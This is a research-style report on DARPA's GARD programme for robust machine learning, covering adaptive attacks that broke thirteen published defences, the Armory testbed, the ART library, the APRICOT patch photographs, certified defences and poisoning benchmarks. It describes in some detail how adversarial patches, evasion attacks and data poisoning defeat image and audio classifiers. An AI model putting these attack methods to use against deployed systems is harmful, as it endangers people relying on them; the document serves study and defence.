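These scores are only as reliable as the attack used to compute *M*, so GARD's restriction to published attacks mattered a great deal. The rule stopped teams from spending money meant for defences on inventing attacks, and it let DARPA run the same test on every defence. It also risked passing a weak new defence that published attacks couldn't break.

A year after the announcement, Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters. They chose thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, each illustrating a different idea. They did not drop any after seeing the results. In response to earlier criticism, more researchers had begun testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Ten of the thirteen papers included such a test.

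For each defence, they read the paper and the code, guessed where the weakness lay, and built the simplest attack that would exploit it. They got past all thirteen. Six of the results, all on CIFAR-10, allow a direct comparison of accuracy under attack:

| Defence | Inventors' test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% | 0% |
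| Error Correcting Codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% | 37% |
| Mixup Inference | 57% | 44% |

The drops range from 13 points to more than 50. Some of the other defences flag suspicious inputs instead of trying to classify them correctly, so an average over all thirteen would not be very meaningful. The model behind Mixup Inference kept 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so the defence added about one point. ME-Net and k-Winners Take All left their models less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

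The only audio defence did no better. It protected speech recognition by checking whether the transcript of part of a recording matched the same part of the full transcript. Its inventors had tested it against three adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team fooled both the recogniser and the check every time, and to do so they had to increase the typical change to the sound wave only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536. DARPA was asking for audio defences a hundred times better than the baseline by the end of GARD.

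Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the tools for a proper test already existed and that inventors were using them badly, so GARD did not necessarily need new kinds of attack. Their attack on Ensemble Diversity, a defence that trains several networks to disagree, began with the inventors' own code. Tripling the size of each step cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running the attack for 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps cut it to 10%, and three attempts per picture cut it to 7%. The team then switched to a published attack by Brendel and colleagues, which starts from a wrongly classified picture and works back towards the original. Repeating that attack a few times reduced accuracy to zero.

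The effect of DARPA's rule depends on what counts as a published attack. Projected gradient descent is published, but whoever runs it must still choose the number of steps and the quantity to maximise. That choice can matter a lot, as it did for Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, a defence with a separate detector for each class. An attacker has to fool only the detector for the wrong class that the model has picked. The inventors tested the defence with an attack that also raised the scores of the other detectors, which wasted much of the change they were allowed to make to the input. Tramèr's team had expected the defence to hold, but when they targeted only the right detector, accuracy for one version fell from 30% to 11%. If GARD's testers could make changes like that, the rule hardly limited them, but if they had to run each attack exactly as published, many of the thirteen defences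 would probably have kept their inflated scores.

DARPA's permission to adapt attacks to a scenario only partly answers the objection, because an attack adapted to a scenario is not necessarily adapted to one team's defence. A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to each defence automatically either. AutoAttack is a widely used set that needs no tuning. Its inventors had tried it on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team broke completely. In a more recent case on the public leaderboard RobustBench, adding a component called MeanSparse to a leading model appeared to raise its accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.67% to 44.78% on the 100-class version of CIFAR. An attack adapted to the component reduced accuracy to 42.25%, slightly below the figure for the model without it.

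Adaptive testing makes defences harder to compare, which is a problem for a programme like GARD. If each defence faces its own attack, *M* and *B* no longer come from the same test, and a defence may score low because its tester was more skilled. DARPA wanted Armory to provide repeatable tests. But a real attacker would also choose whatever works best against the system he is attacking, so defences should be compared on their worst results.

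### What the evaluators did in practice

The evaluators seem to have gone further than the announcement required. Armory's documentation describes eleven GARD scenarios, dated between June 2020 and January 2022, and states that adaptive attacks "will be performed on defenses" in ten of them. Two scenarios from June 2020, on aerial photographs and speaker recognition, were also to include white-box attacks. DARPA had not planned to use those until phase 3, so the teams faced them about two years early.

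The exception is a set of more than 1,000 photographs of real scenes containing printed patches. A patch can't be redesigned after it is photographed, so a team could tune its defence to those fixed attacks. The evaluators therefore used a second set of photographs, with green screens where the patches would go. They could compute a new patch against each defence and insert it digitally, with lighting that made it look printed. This kept some of the realism of a physical attack.

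Their choice of baseline was less demanding. DARPA had mentioned adversarial training, but most of the scenarios used JPEG, MP3 or video compression. These are clean-up filters, a kind of defence that Athalye's team had shown how to defeat in 2018, so a high DIBD against them would be weak evidence of how a defence compared with the best available. For one of the street-scene tests, Armory gives no result with JPEG compression because its version of the filter blocked gradients, an obstacle that Athalye's team had got round.

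Testing continued to the end of the programme. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*, a copy of the software's release notes, lists a version for an eighth round of evaluation in October 2023, which fits DARPA's plan of two rounds a year for four years. An earlier release included a tutorial on adaptive attacks. The documents do not show how hard the evaluators tried to break each defence. A promise of adaptive attacks is weak evidence that they tried hard, since most of the inventors whose defences failed in 2020 had also used such attacks.

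Armory's developers published results only for the models and standard defences they supplied to the teams. These results do not include any team's DFOM or DIBD, and it is unclear whether DARPA published those scores elsewhere. It is therefore unknown whether any team met the phase 3 targets or how many passed phase 1.

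## The testbed, toolbox and datasets

The teams' scores are missing, but the tools used to produce them are public. In December 2021, DARPA announced a free collection consisting of the testbed Armory, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a set of photographs called APRICOT, and self-study material from Google Research. Bruce Draper, who ran GARD at the time, compared the release with cryptography, where systems improve because anyone may try to break them.

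GARD funded Armory from the start. IBM had already released ART, and MITRE had collected the APRICOT photographs in the summer of 2019, before the first GARD awards began. These different origins mattered later, when DARPA's funding ended.

### One evaluation, step by step

Two Six Technologies built Armory so that researchers could repeat a test of a defence under the same conditions. One of GARD's own tests, for example, involves software that tracks a pedestrian through a simulated street video. The settings for that test are in a copy of Armory's code on uithub, a site that displays software repositories.

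1. The user starts with a *configuration file*, a short text file that names the dataset, the model, the attack, the defence and the measurements. This one names a set of 20 street videos and a ready-trained tracking program called GOTURN.
2. The user types `armory run` and the name of the file. As Armory's documentation explains, this starts a *container*, a sealed package with fixed versions of the software that the test needs. Armory also fetches the tracker's code from another public repository.
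3. Inside the container, a program called a *scenario* applies the threat model. According to Armory's list of scenarios, every frame contains a green screen. The attacker may cover it with any pattern but has to keep the same pattern for the whole video.
4. Armory wraps the tracker in a standard form that ART's attacks can work with, and measures how well it follows the pedestrian when nobody is attacking.
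5. The attack has white-box access to the tracker. It adjusts the pattern 100 times, each time in a direction that should increase the tracker's error.
6. This file leaves the defence blank, so the result shows the damage to an unprotected tracker. A second file repeats the test with video compression as the defence.
7. Armory calculates how far the tracker's box overlaps the pedestrian's true position, and how much of the picture the attacker changed. It writes the averages to a results file and removes the container.

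Once a team's own defence is in a third file, an evaluator has all the measurements that DFOM and DIBD require. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, the software can also record the processor time that the model and the attack used, which DARPA wanted to know.

This design makes tests easy to repeat and compare. Every attack and defence follows ART's standard form, so a user can replace one with another by changing a few lines. Armory also prepares each dataset in one fixed way. According to Armory's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this is done to make it simpler to measure how much an attack changed the input and to compare defences. The results file includes Armory's version number, with a code that identifies the exact version if somebody has modified the software.

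Version numbers were useful because Armory had bugs. In one poisoning test, based on an attack called Witches' Brew, the software designed the poison with a model it had not yet trained. Poison made this way is probably much weaker, so any defence would have looked better than it was. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms show that the developers corrected this in version 0.15.3. The faulty test was still repeatable, but anyone with an old results file could see from the version number that the result might be wrong.

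### When the attack is too weak for the defence

A testbed can test two defences against the same attack, but it can't ensure that the attack is a good one. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* contains an example, in which software must find objects in simulated street scenes viewed from above. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the software finds real objects without reporting false ones. Armory offers two methods, Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch, for designing a hostile patch for these scenes.

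| System | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only, no defence | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Camera only, JPEG compression | 0.59 | 0.40 | no result |
| Camera and depth sensor, no defence | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Camera and depth sensor, with a defence | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.16 |

The defended system with a depth sensor loses only 0.09 against Robust DPatch but 0.54 against Adversarial Patch. Both attacks come with Armory and ran on the same 20 pictures. Someone who saw only the first result would think the system fairly safe and have no reason to expect the second.

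One cell is empty because Armory's JPEG filter blocks gradients, which prevented a test with the stronger attack. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, which covers software that tracks several pedestrians at once, has the same gap. The stronger attack cut the unprotected tracker's score from 0.55 to 0.32 and the weaker one cut it to 0.48, but the developers tried only the weaker attack on the tracker with JPEG compression.

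An evaluator can fill such gaps by writing a new attack, because a configuration file can name the user's own code in place of an attack from ART. Armory's tutorial on adaptive attacks gives examples. In one, the classifier rounds every pixel value, which blocks gradients. The attack alters pictures using a copy of the classifier without the rounding, then tries them on the original, much as Athalye's team did with clean-up filters. Another classifier erases a random half of each picture, so the attack uses 100 different erasures at a time to depend less on any single one. The tutorial explains how to build these attacks but doesn't claim they are strong. Someone still has to study each defence to find its weaknesses.

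Google Research's self-study material was meant to teach that skill. It contains defences that use common ideas and are known to be broken, which DARPA called "test dummies". Researchers practise by working out why these defences fail. Teaching the skill made sense if Tramèr and colleagues were right that inventors of defences already had adequate tools but used them badly. It is unclear how many people worked through the exercises.

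### MITRE's scenarios

The configuration files for the pedestrian tracker and a speech-recognition test are labelled "contributed by MITRE Corporation". MITRE and Two Six added new tests in each round of evaluation, and by the end the tests covered much more than altered still images.

One test uses a classifier that combines radar and optical satellite images to sort places into 17 types of local climate. The attacker may alter the radar image or the optical one, but not both, so the test checks whether a second sensor can make up for an attack on the first, as DARPA hoped. In the test that uses street scenes with a depth sensor, the attacker may alter both the images and the depth data, which is how DARPA had expected attackers to respond.

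An attacker can try to make speech recognition software produce a transcript that contradicts what the speaker said while changing very few words. Such an attack would barely raise the usual measure of error, the share of words the software gets wrong, so Armory also measures whether the false transcript contradicts the true one.

One set of backdoor tests mixes the sound of clapping into recordings of spoken commands, with the poisoned share of the training data set at levels from 0 to 30%. Another adds pictures of bullet holes or a peace sign to photographs of German traffic signs. The developers compared ordinary defences with two artificial ones, a "perfect filter" and a "random filter". The perfect filter shows roughly the best result that removing poisoned examples could achieve, and a defence is useful only if it beats the random filter.

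Most of the patches in these tests existed only in software. For patches that somebody had really printed and photographed, GARD relied on APRICOT.

### APRICOT

Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) described in *APRICOT* how they made the dataset at MITRE. They wanted patches that make an object detector report something that isn't there. A self-driving car that mistook a patch on the road for another car, for example, might brake or swerve for no apparent reason.

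They designed 60 patches, a circle and a square for each combination of ten target objects (such as an apple, a cat or a person) and three widely used detectors. A pattern that works in a digital file often fails after printing, because the camera sees it from a new angle and in different light. They therefore looked for patterns that work on average over many conditions:

$$\hat{p}=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[L\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\Big]$$

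Here *p* is the patch, *x* is a random background picture, and *t* places the patch in the picture at a random position, size and rotation. The detector is *f*, and *y*′ is the object the attacker wants it to report. *L* is small when the detector reports that object, and 𝔼 is the average of *L* over backgrounds and placements. The chosen patch, *p̂*, gives the lowest average. This method is called Expectation over Transformation.

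The team printed each patch about 10 inches wide on matte card. Twenty volunteers each received three patches at random and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places, indoors and outdoors, varying the distance and angle. The result was 1,011 photographs, with between 10 and 42 of each patch. A patch typically fills about 2% of the picture.

Braunegg and colleagues measured the effect by counting how often a detector reported an object on or around the patch with more than 30% confidence. The table gives the rates for patches tested on the detector they were designed against, first when inserted digitally into pictures and then in the photographs.

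| Detector | Target object, digital | Target object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The attacks worked less well in the real world, but printing isn't the only reason. The digital patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture, much more than most of the photographed ones. Among patches that filled less than 10%, Faster R-CNN reported the target object in 7% of the digital pictures and 15% of the photographs. Patch size therefore probably explains much of the overall drop in how often Faster R-CNN reported the target object.

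The rates for "any object" need even more caution. Patches designed for SSD fooled Faster R-CNN in 39% of photographs, almost as often as its own patches did. Patches made for Faster R-CNN fooled RetinaNet more often (34%) than RetinaNet's own patches did (29%). The detectors also often reported kites, which are brightly coloured too. This suggests that a colourful printed shape can confuse a detector even if it hasn't been optimised. The volunteers photographed no harmless prints for comparison, so the data can't separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of a colourful print.

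The MITRE team also trained a detector on ordinary pictures with patches pasted in, and it found the real printed patches with an average precision of 0.943. But a detector trained on patches of random noise did nearly as well, at 0.936. Both had apparently learned to spot bright, busy patterns, and the team warned that an attacker could make patches with more natural colours.

*Segment and Complete* (2021) proposed a defence that finds and removes patches, and tested it on the APRICOT photographs. It also added outlines to the photographs that mark exactly which pixels belong to each patch.

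DARPA said that the APRICOT dataset lets users project things in 3D, but Braunegg and colleagues describe only ordinary photographs. DARPA may have been thinking of Dynamic APRICOT, the later set with green screens.

### The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox

ART is a Python library of attacks and defences. IBM released it at the RSA security conference in 2018, according to an IBM presentation published by LF AI (2020), a Linux Foundation body that hosts open-source AI projects. At first it mainly contained evasion attacks and defences against them. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0* announced a poisoning defence that groups training examples by the activity they cause inside the network and looks for groups that seem out of place. Version 1.0 extended ART beyond deep networks and images to older kinds of machine learning and to tables of data, which IBM Research's *Adversarial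 Robustness Toolbox* says are common in business.

The library now covers four kinds of attack: evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference. In *extraction*, the attacker sends a model many inputs and uses its answers to build a copy. In *inference*, the attacker learns private facts about the training data, such as whether it included a particular person's record. (GARD uses "inference attack" differently, to mean evasion.) IBM pointed out that attackers can combine these methods. For instance, someone who has copied a model can study the copy to design a much better evasion attack on the original.

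ART has a wider scope than GARD, which helped pay for it, because ART covers privacy attacks and GARD did not. According to the PyPI page for *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, a DARPA contract "partially" supported the work. DARPA said it wanted to turn ART into a definitive standard and to add datasets and evaluation methods.

It is hard to tell which parts of ART exist because of GARD. One documented case is version 1.10.3, which improved an attack on video trackers that GARD was using. Armory's release notes mention eight versions of ART from 1.10.3 to 1.16, so GARD also gave IBM's developers a regular and demanding user. But some of GARD's work stayed in Armory. The copy of Armory on uithub has about twenty files of attack code in a folder of experimental additions to ART, including the attacks designed for the simulated street scenes.

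The LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts ART, so the project doesn't formally depend on IBM. Hosting a project doesn't necessarily include paying anyone to work on it, however. The Linux Foundation's project page shows separate mailing lists for announcements, technical discussion and governance.

### Who maintains the tools

After the October 2023 release, Armory's developers made only two small fixes. According to Ecosyste.ms, the code last changed on 19 January 2024, a few months before the last of the documented university awards ended. In 2025 the project still had 73 open bug reports and requests. It was still downloaded about 230 times a month, though some of those downloads may have been automatic.

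The last two repairs both fixed errors that appeared after NumPy, a library that Armory uses for calculations, dropped an old feature. Abandoned software can stop working after changes like this. Armory's containers protect it from some of them by keeping older versions of other software. But Armory also downloads datasets and trained models from Amazon's storage service, which somebody has to keep paying for.

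The developers had few outsiders to take over from them. Three people at Two Six Technologies made 57% of the 2,030 recorded changes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*. Two Six instead moved part of the work into a new program, armory-library, which users can build into their own software and run without Armory's containers.

DARPA and a second funder paid for *armory-library*. Its Ecosyste.ms page reproduces an acknowledgement of both DARPA and a US Army contract for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which builds tools for testing AI. The contract number dates it to fiscal 2023, so the new money arrived before GARD ended. JATIC belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office that received GARD tools.

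The new program specialises in evasion attacks on software that classifies images or finds objects in them, whereas the old one, GARD's Armory, also covered poisoning, sound and video. The new program's developers said they planned to add poisoning and model inversion later. The project was still active when Ecosyste.ms collected its figures in 2025. Three people had made 73 changes in the previous year, but the software had only 61 downloads in a month.

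By May 2026 armory-library looked weaker. Depscope's *armory-library*, an automated assessment of the package, gave it 5 out of 25 for maintenance and counted three downloads a week. The latest version, 24.6.1, probably came out in June 2024, judging by the numbering of version 23.10.4, which came out in October 2023. JATIC may have funded tools that the Pentagon uses privately, which public download counts would miss. Outside government, though, armory-library has not replaced Armory as a shared test for researchers.

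ART has done better. It had a sponsor and users before GARD, and its developers kept releasing new versions after the programme ended. NewReleases' *github Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0* describes a version from mid-2025 that added a new measure of robustness and support for recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and removed support for two ageing machine-learning systems. ART's followers on the code-sharing site GitHub grew from about 1,800 in October 2020 to about 6,000 in June 2026, according to Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*.

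Even so, work on ART seems to have slowed. Version 1.20.1, from 2025, was still the latest in June 2026. Release Alert lists a security flaw in every version up to that one, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10, and showed no corrected release at the time of listing. One part of ART loads models from files without using a setting that would block hidden code, so a hostile file could run such code. This matters because people use ART to test models, including models from sources they may not trust.

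APRICOT should stay usable for as long as somebody hosts it, because photographs need less upkeep than software. By December 2025, the original Armory had not changed for almost two years, but DARPA's programme page still offered all four products, with a note telling researchers to "check back often for updates".

The field has moved to language models, but neither ART nor armory-library seems to have followed. The notes for ART 1.20.0 list no attacks on language models, and armory-library's plans for poisoning and model inversion don't mention them. GARD had made text optional for its teams, and none of the scenarios in Armory's documentation attacks a model that takes text as input.

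## What the funded research found

Since the teams' scores are missing, the best evidence of what GARD achieved is the research its teams published. Seven papers from 2020 to 2024, selected from a larger body of work, cover theory, evasion attacks, patches and poisoning. Six name GARD in their acknowledgements, and the other, from Intel, cites a number that two of the six give for GARD. Five of the seven also list other funders, such as the NSF and the Office of Naval Research, so GARD deserves only part of the credit. The acknowledgements show that GARD money reached Johns Hopkins and the University of Wisconsin, but give no amounts.

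### Proving that no attack will work

A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind and size will alter a model's answer to a particular input. Within those limits, it shows that a defence will hold even against a cleverer attacker, which tests can't show.

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), a team mostly at Maryland, first tested two defences that clean up a picture before classifying it. Local Gradient Smoothing dims areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they do in most adversarial patches. Digital Watermarking blanks out areas where small changes would have an unusually strong effect on the classifier's error. On ImageNet photographs with a patch 42 pixels wide, accuracy was 78% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 56% with Digital Watermarking when the attack was designed without considering the defences,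 but fell to 14% and 13% when it was designed to counter them. The attack in *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) later succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against four patch defences, including these two.

Chiang's team therefore built a defence that comes with certificates, which they describe as the first for patches. They adapted a method called *interval bound propagation*:

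1. Choose a position for the patch. Each pixel under it could have any value from 0 to 1, and every other pixel keeps its value.
2. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network's first layer could take. A unit that doubles a covered pixel and subtracts an uncovered pixel of 0.3, for example, must lie between −0.3 and 1.7.
3. Do the same for each later layer, using the ranges from the layer before.
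4. Compare the final scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct label beats the highest possible score for every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer.
5. Repeat for every position.

The ranges are too wide because the calculation treats the units as independent. Two units that copy the same pixel always have the same value, but the calculation allows one to be 0 while the other is 1. The team therefore trained the network to keep its ranges narrow.

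Checking every position takes a lot of computation because a patch *n* pixels wide has (*m* − *n* + 1)² positions in a picture *m* pixels wide. That is 784 for a 5-pixel patch on a CIFAR-10 picture and 66,564 for a 42-pixel patch on a picture 299 pixels wide. During training, the team checked only a few positions per picture, which they picked at random or with a second network that predicted the most dangerous ones. They checked every position for the final certificate.

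No later attack can break a certificate within its limits, but those limits exclude attackers who use a larger patch. Researchers have instead looked for better certificates, and that work was still going on in October 2026, when *MRCert* appeared.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins used a proof to study what makes a model robust in the first place. Most earlier theory dealt with very simple models. In *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020) chose one that learns its own way of describing the data, as deep networks do. *Sparse coding* describes a picture as a sum of a few building blocks, or atoms, from a learned dictionary. For a picture *x* and a dictionary *D*, it looks for the list of quantities *z* that minimises

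$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x-Dz\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The left-hand term measures how badly the atoms reproduce the picture, and the right-hand term measures how heavily the description uses them. A larger λ favours descriptions with fewer atoms. A simple classifier then assigns a label based on *z*.

Sulam and his co-authors measured an attack by its total size ν, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. They proved that it cannot change the label if

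$$\nu\le\min\left\{\frac{\tau}{2},\;\frac{\rho\sqrt{1-\eta}}{c}\right\}$$

Here τ measures how far the unused atoms are from coming into use, and ρ is the winning label's lead over the runner-up. η is the overlap between atoms, and *c* is the largest difference between the weights the classifier gives the atoms for any two labels.

The proof has two steps. First, if ν is below τ/2, the attack can't bring in atoms from outside a small set, so it changes *z* by at most ν/√(1 − η). Second, a change in *z* reduces the winner's lead by at most *c* times the size of the change, so the label stays the same if the lead is larger than that reduction. If τ is 0.2, ρ is 0.1, √(1 − η) is 0.9 and *c* is 1.5, the two limits on ν are 0.1 and 0.06, and the certificate covers attacks up to 0.06, on a scale where the whole picture has size at most 1.

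Raising λ allows larger certificates, because ν can never exceed λ/2, but it also makes the description cruder and can reduce accuracy. On 200 MNIST digits, the method certified about as many correct answers as *randomised smoothing*, a standard technique that classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. The new certificate takes much less computation and is guaranteed to be correct, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong. However, the method works only with sparse coding, while smoothing works with any classifier.

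The team also proved a limit on how much worse the model can do under attack on new pictures than on its training pictures. The limit depends mainly on √((*d* + 1)*p*/*m*), for *d* pixels, *p* atoms and *m* training examples. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training pictures and the team's 256 atoms, this comes to about 1.8, and a further factor makes the limit larger. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that model. It is still useful for understanding the effect of attacks, which add only a small term to the limit. The team calls its model "relatively simple".

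### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training has no such proofs behind it, but it worked best in practice. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that it can make a model rely more on *spurious features*, which correlate with the right label in the training data but are not part of the object, such as the water behind a duck.

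Adversarial training can make a model rely on spurious features, as a small example shows. Suppose a model predicts a number from one genuine feature with a weight of 1, and an attacker can change the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. The attacker can then shift the prediction by up to ε. Now add a spurious feature that always has the same value as the genuine one in training. The model can give each feature a weight of ½ and make the same predictions, but the attacker can now shift them by only 0.71ε, because √(½² + ½²) is about 0.71. Adversarial training therefore favours using both features. If they later stop matching, half of the prediction will depend on an irrelevant feature.

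Splitting the weight no longer helps if the attacker may change *every* feature by up to ε, as in most work on images, because ½ε + ½ε is still ε. Using the spurious feature helps only if it varies on a larger scale. If its value is always three times that of the genuine one, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same prediction, and the attacker can shift that prediction by only ⅓ε.

Moayeri and his co-authors proved a general version for linear models. They then tested 20 adversarially trained networks, ten trained against attacks of limited total size and ten against attacks with a limit on each pixel. In one test, they moved objects onto backgrounds from other classes. An ordinary network lost 9.7% of its accuracy, and an adversarially trained one of the same design lost 18.9%. Nine of the ten networks trained with the limit on total size lost more accuracy than ordinary networks did, compared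 with only five of the ten trained with the per-pixel limit, a difference the theory predicts.

Another comparison supports the same explanation. On blurred or noisy pictures, the adversarially trained networks did only as much worse as their lower accuracy on normal pictures would predict. They did worse than predicted on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Blur degrades both the object and its background, while ObjectNet has objects appear against backgrounds where they aren't usually found.

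DARPA's two ratios would not have detected this drawback, because they compare accuracy on the same task. The drawback matters to anyone who uses a model in settings that look different from its training images.

### Defending against more than one kind of attack

DARPA had also complained that adversarial training protects only against the changes used in training. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, tried to widen the protection. They used a generative model that converts a picture into a list of numbers and back without losing anything. A small change to those numbers gives another plausible picture. Their training attack changes both the numbers and the pixels, so the classifier learns from a wider range of altered pictures. They also blended pairs of training pictures before attacking them, because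 blending them afterwards would have weakened the attack.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. TRADES is an earlier variant of adversarial training that encourages the classifier to give similar answers to similar pictures. AutoAttack could change pixels only by as much as the attacks used in training. The last three columns show accuracy under attacks that none of the models had trained on. One warps the picture, one alters its JPEG-compressed form, and one has a limit on the total change.

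| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Warping | JPEG | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7% | 0% | 29.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 84.2% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 26.7% | 18.8% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 48.9% | 54.7% | 32.6% | 22.7% |
| Lau's method | 83.2% | 47.6% | 59.7% | 30.0% | 23.2% |

Lau's method beat plain adversarial training against every attack, by almost 15 points for warping. It barely beat TRADES on CIFAR-10, averaging 49.25% against 49.13% across all the tests Lau's team ran. Its lead was bigger on larger pictures derived from ImageNet, with 56.4% against 46.8% when the attacker had a limit on the total change. But a generative model had redrawn all of those pictures, which suits a method that relies on such a model, and real photographs would suit it less well.

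These results are probably reliable because the final model is an ordinary classifier, with no added filter or detector for an adaptive attack to bypass.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, by Chen, Raghuram and colleagues at Wisconsin (2023), studies classifiers that can reject an input instead of labelling it. Earlier researchers had counted any rejection of an altered input as a success, which favours a system that rejects inputs too readily. One such system for handwritten digits did well by that measure, with 75.5% accuracy under attack, but an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the digits with changes one-twentieth of the permitted size. DARPA had declined to fund detection alone for a similar reason.

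Chen's team counted it as a failure when a system refused to answer on an input that had been changed only slightly. Their defence searches close to each input for a point that gets a different label, and refuses to answer if it finds one.

Suppose an attacker can move a picture by up to ε, and each picture starts at least ¾ε from the boundary where its label would change. The defence refuses to label any picture within ¼ε of that boundary. A picture moved by less than ½ε stays outside this zone and gets the right label. To get a wrong label accepted, the attacker would have to move the picture across the boundary and another ¼ε beyond it, a total of at least ε. Moves between ½ε and ε therefore lead to a refusal at worst.

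Real pictures are often closer to the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could make the defence give a wrong answer, or a refusal that counted as a failure, on 42.9% of pictures, compared with 50.0% for the best alternative. With changes up to twice as large as those used in training, the figures rose to 78.1% and 84.9%. The defence also refuses about 5% of the unaltered pictures that it would have classified correctly, and it must run a small attack of its own on every input.

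The evidence for this improvement depends on how well Chen's team attacked their own defence. They made a serious attempt, designing an attack that reduced one version's accuracy to 57.2%, compared with 61.5% under AutoAttack. Neither figure counts refusals of altered pictures as errors. But Tramèr and colleagues had broken all thirteen defences they examined, including ten whose inventors had tried adaptive attacks, so a test by outsiders would be much stronger evidence.

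### Attacks that were weaker or stronger than they looked

Some of GARD's most useful results were about the attacks themselves. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey that GARD helped to fund, noted that research on poisoning lacked controlled comparisons. Several of the same researchers had begun to make such comparisons at Maryland. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) recreated the conditions in which four attacks had succeeded, then tested those four and two newer ones under common rules.

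In the common tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker could alter 1% of the training pictures, changing each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. In some tests, the victim took a network already trained on other data and retrained only its last layer. The attacker either had a copy of that network or had to design the poison on a different one. In the remaining test, the victim trained a network from scratch. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

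| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer, network known | Last layer, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex Polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean Label Backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | not tested | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26% |

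Feature Collision came from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which Tom Goldstein's group helped write. DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which GARD built on, partly funded that work. Goldstein later helped show that the attack was less dangerous than it had seemed.

Feature Collision's success rate fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common training procedure and randomly flipped and cropped the training pictures, as is standard. Flipping the picture that the attacker wanted the model to misclassify cut the rate to 7%. Earlier researchers had run few trials, sometimes only ten, and had often used a single pair of classes, such as frogs and aeroplanes. The Maryland team ran 100 trials with random pairs.

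Data poisoning is still a real threat. On a larger image dataset, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and Witches' Brew 32% against networks trained from scratch. But an attack that works only 1% of the time is no use for testing a defence. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, still cites the benchmark.

Physical attacks were stronger than many people had assumed. Printers and cameras distort colours, which destroys faint patterns, so most physical attacks had used bold patterns that people would notice. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), mostly at Intel, found a way to account for the distortion while keeping the pattern almost invisible. Jason Martin, who led Intel's GARD project, was a co-author.

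Xu and colleagues printed six photographs and photographed the prints with a phone. A standard classifier got five of the six right without an attack, and none after pixel values were changed by at most 4 steps out of 255. They also recreated 20 street scenes from GARD's seventh evaluation in a simulator. An object detector's average precision fell from 43.29% to 4.22% when a faint pattern covered one surface in each scene. Both tests were small, and the detector was attacked only in simulation. They did not test any defences.

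Xu's team also exposed a weakness in GARD's tests. The evaluators had inserted patches into finished pictures, whereas Xu's team put them into the simulated scene, where lighting and nearby objects affected them. An attack with Armory's settings then cut the detector's score only to 38.73%, even with no limit on how bold the pattern could be. With Intel's correction, an equally bold pattern cut it to zero. GARD's method could therefore overstate the danger of an ordinary attack in a real street and understate what a better one could do.

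### How far robustness improved

The longest-running measure of progress is accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. By 2019, outsiders' attacks had reduced the accuracy of Mądry's model to 44.71%. In 2023, Chen and colleagues noted that even the best models on the RobustBench leaderboard reached only about 67%. The record rose to 73.71% in 2024, the year GARD ended. This gain of 29 points in five years was measured on small images and against one kind of attack.

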